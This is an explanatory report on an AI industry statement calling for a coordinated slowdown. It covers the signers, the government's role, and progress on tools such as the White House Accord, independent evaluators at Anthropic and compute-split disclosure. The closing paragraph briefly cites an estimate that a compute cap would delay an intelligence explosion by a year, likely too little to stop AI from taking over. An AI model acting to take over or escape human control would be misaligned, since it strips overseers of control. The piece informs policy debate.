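Nearly a quarter of these 1,134 people signed anonymously. By 19 September the total had reached 1,386. Almost half of the first day's signers came from one company, so the total is a poor guide to how many people at each rival would support a slowdown.

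The signers' seniority is more impressive, as they include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, the Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the statement, according to Reuters. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

Most of these people gave up little by signing, and their signatures committed their employers to nothing. The statement set no deadline or budget, and it left the government to build the tools. There are good reasons for this, since companies can't negotiate treaties and a binding deal between them might break competition law. But companies could design and test many of the tools themselves. John Schulman, one of the signers, said he would like them to start before the government got involved.

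The government was also an awkward choice of organiser. Nolan notes that the Trump administration had spent the previous two months restricting some advanced models and selectively releasing others, with few rules and little transparency. Sutskever added that pacing would work only if countries did it together, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

### What has followed

By early December, companies and governments had built parts of what the signers wanted, though nothing that could slow the whole field:

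| Tool | Progress since July | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for all the leading American companies | The White House Accord, signed in September | Penalties and any limit on speed |
| An agreed place to stop | OpenAI's proposal for common limits | Agreement from rivals |
| International cooperation | An incident channel between the United States and China | Any limit on training |
| Outside checks | Evaluators inside Anthropic | The same access at every rival, and freedom to publish the evidence |

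According to Basu, the one-page Accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. If officials share Sacks's view, the Accord may make them less willing to set up anything stronger.

Companies have also discussed designs among themselves. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman described to OpenAI's staff three proposals that the industry had considered. It predicts that OpenAI will find it hard to get all the leading developers to agree.

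Outside checks have progressed the most. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work as embedded evaluators. Anthropic was also working with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. In November the team published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The same day, ABC News reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before.

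METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removal. Anthropic explained that the details might help other developers move faster. That worry is reasonable, but it makes it harder to use evaluators to reassure rivals, who may need to see the same evidence that would help them move faster.

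Publishing how a company splits its computing power between uses would reveal less. Dean and Larsen propose that companies regularly disclose the split and that an independent auditor verify it. They roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think this would probably be too short to prevent AI from taking over, and would use the year to build a more durable international arrangement.
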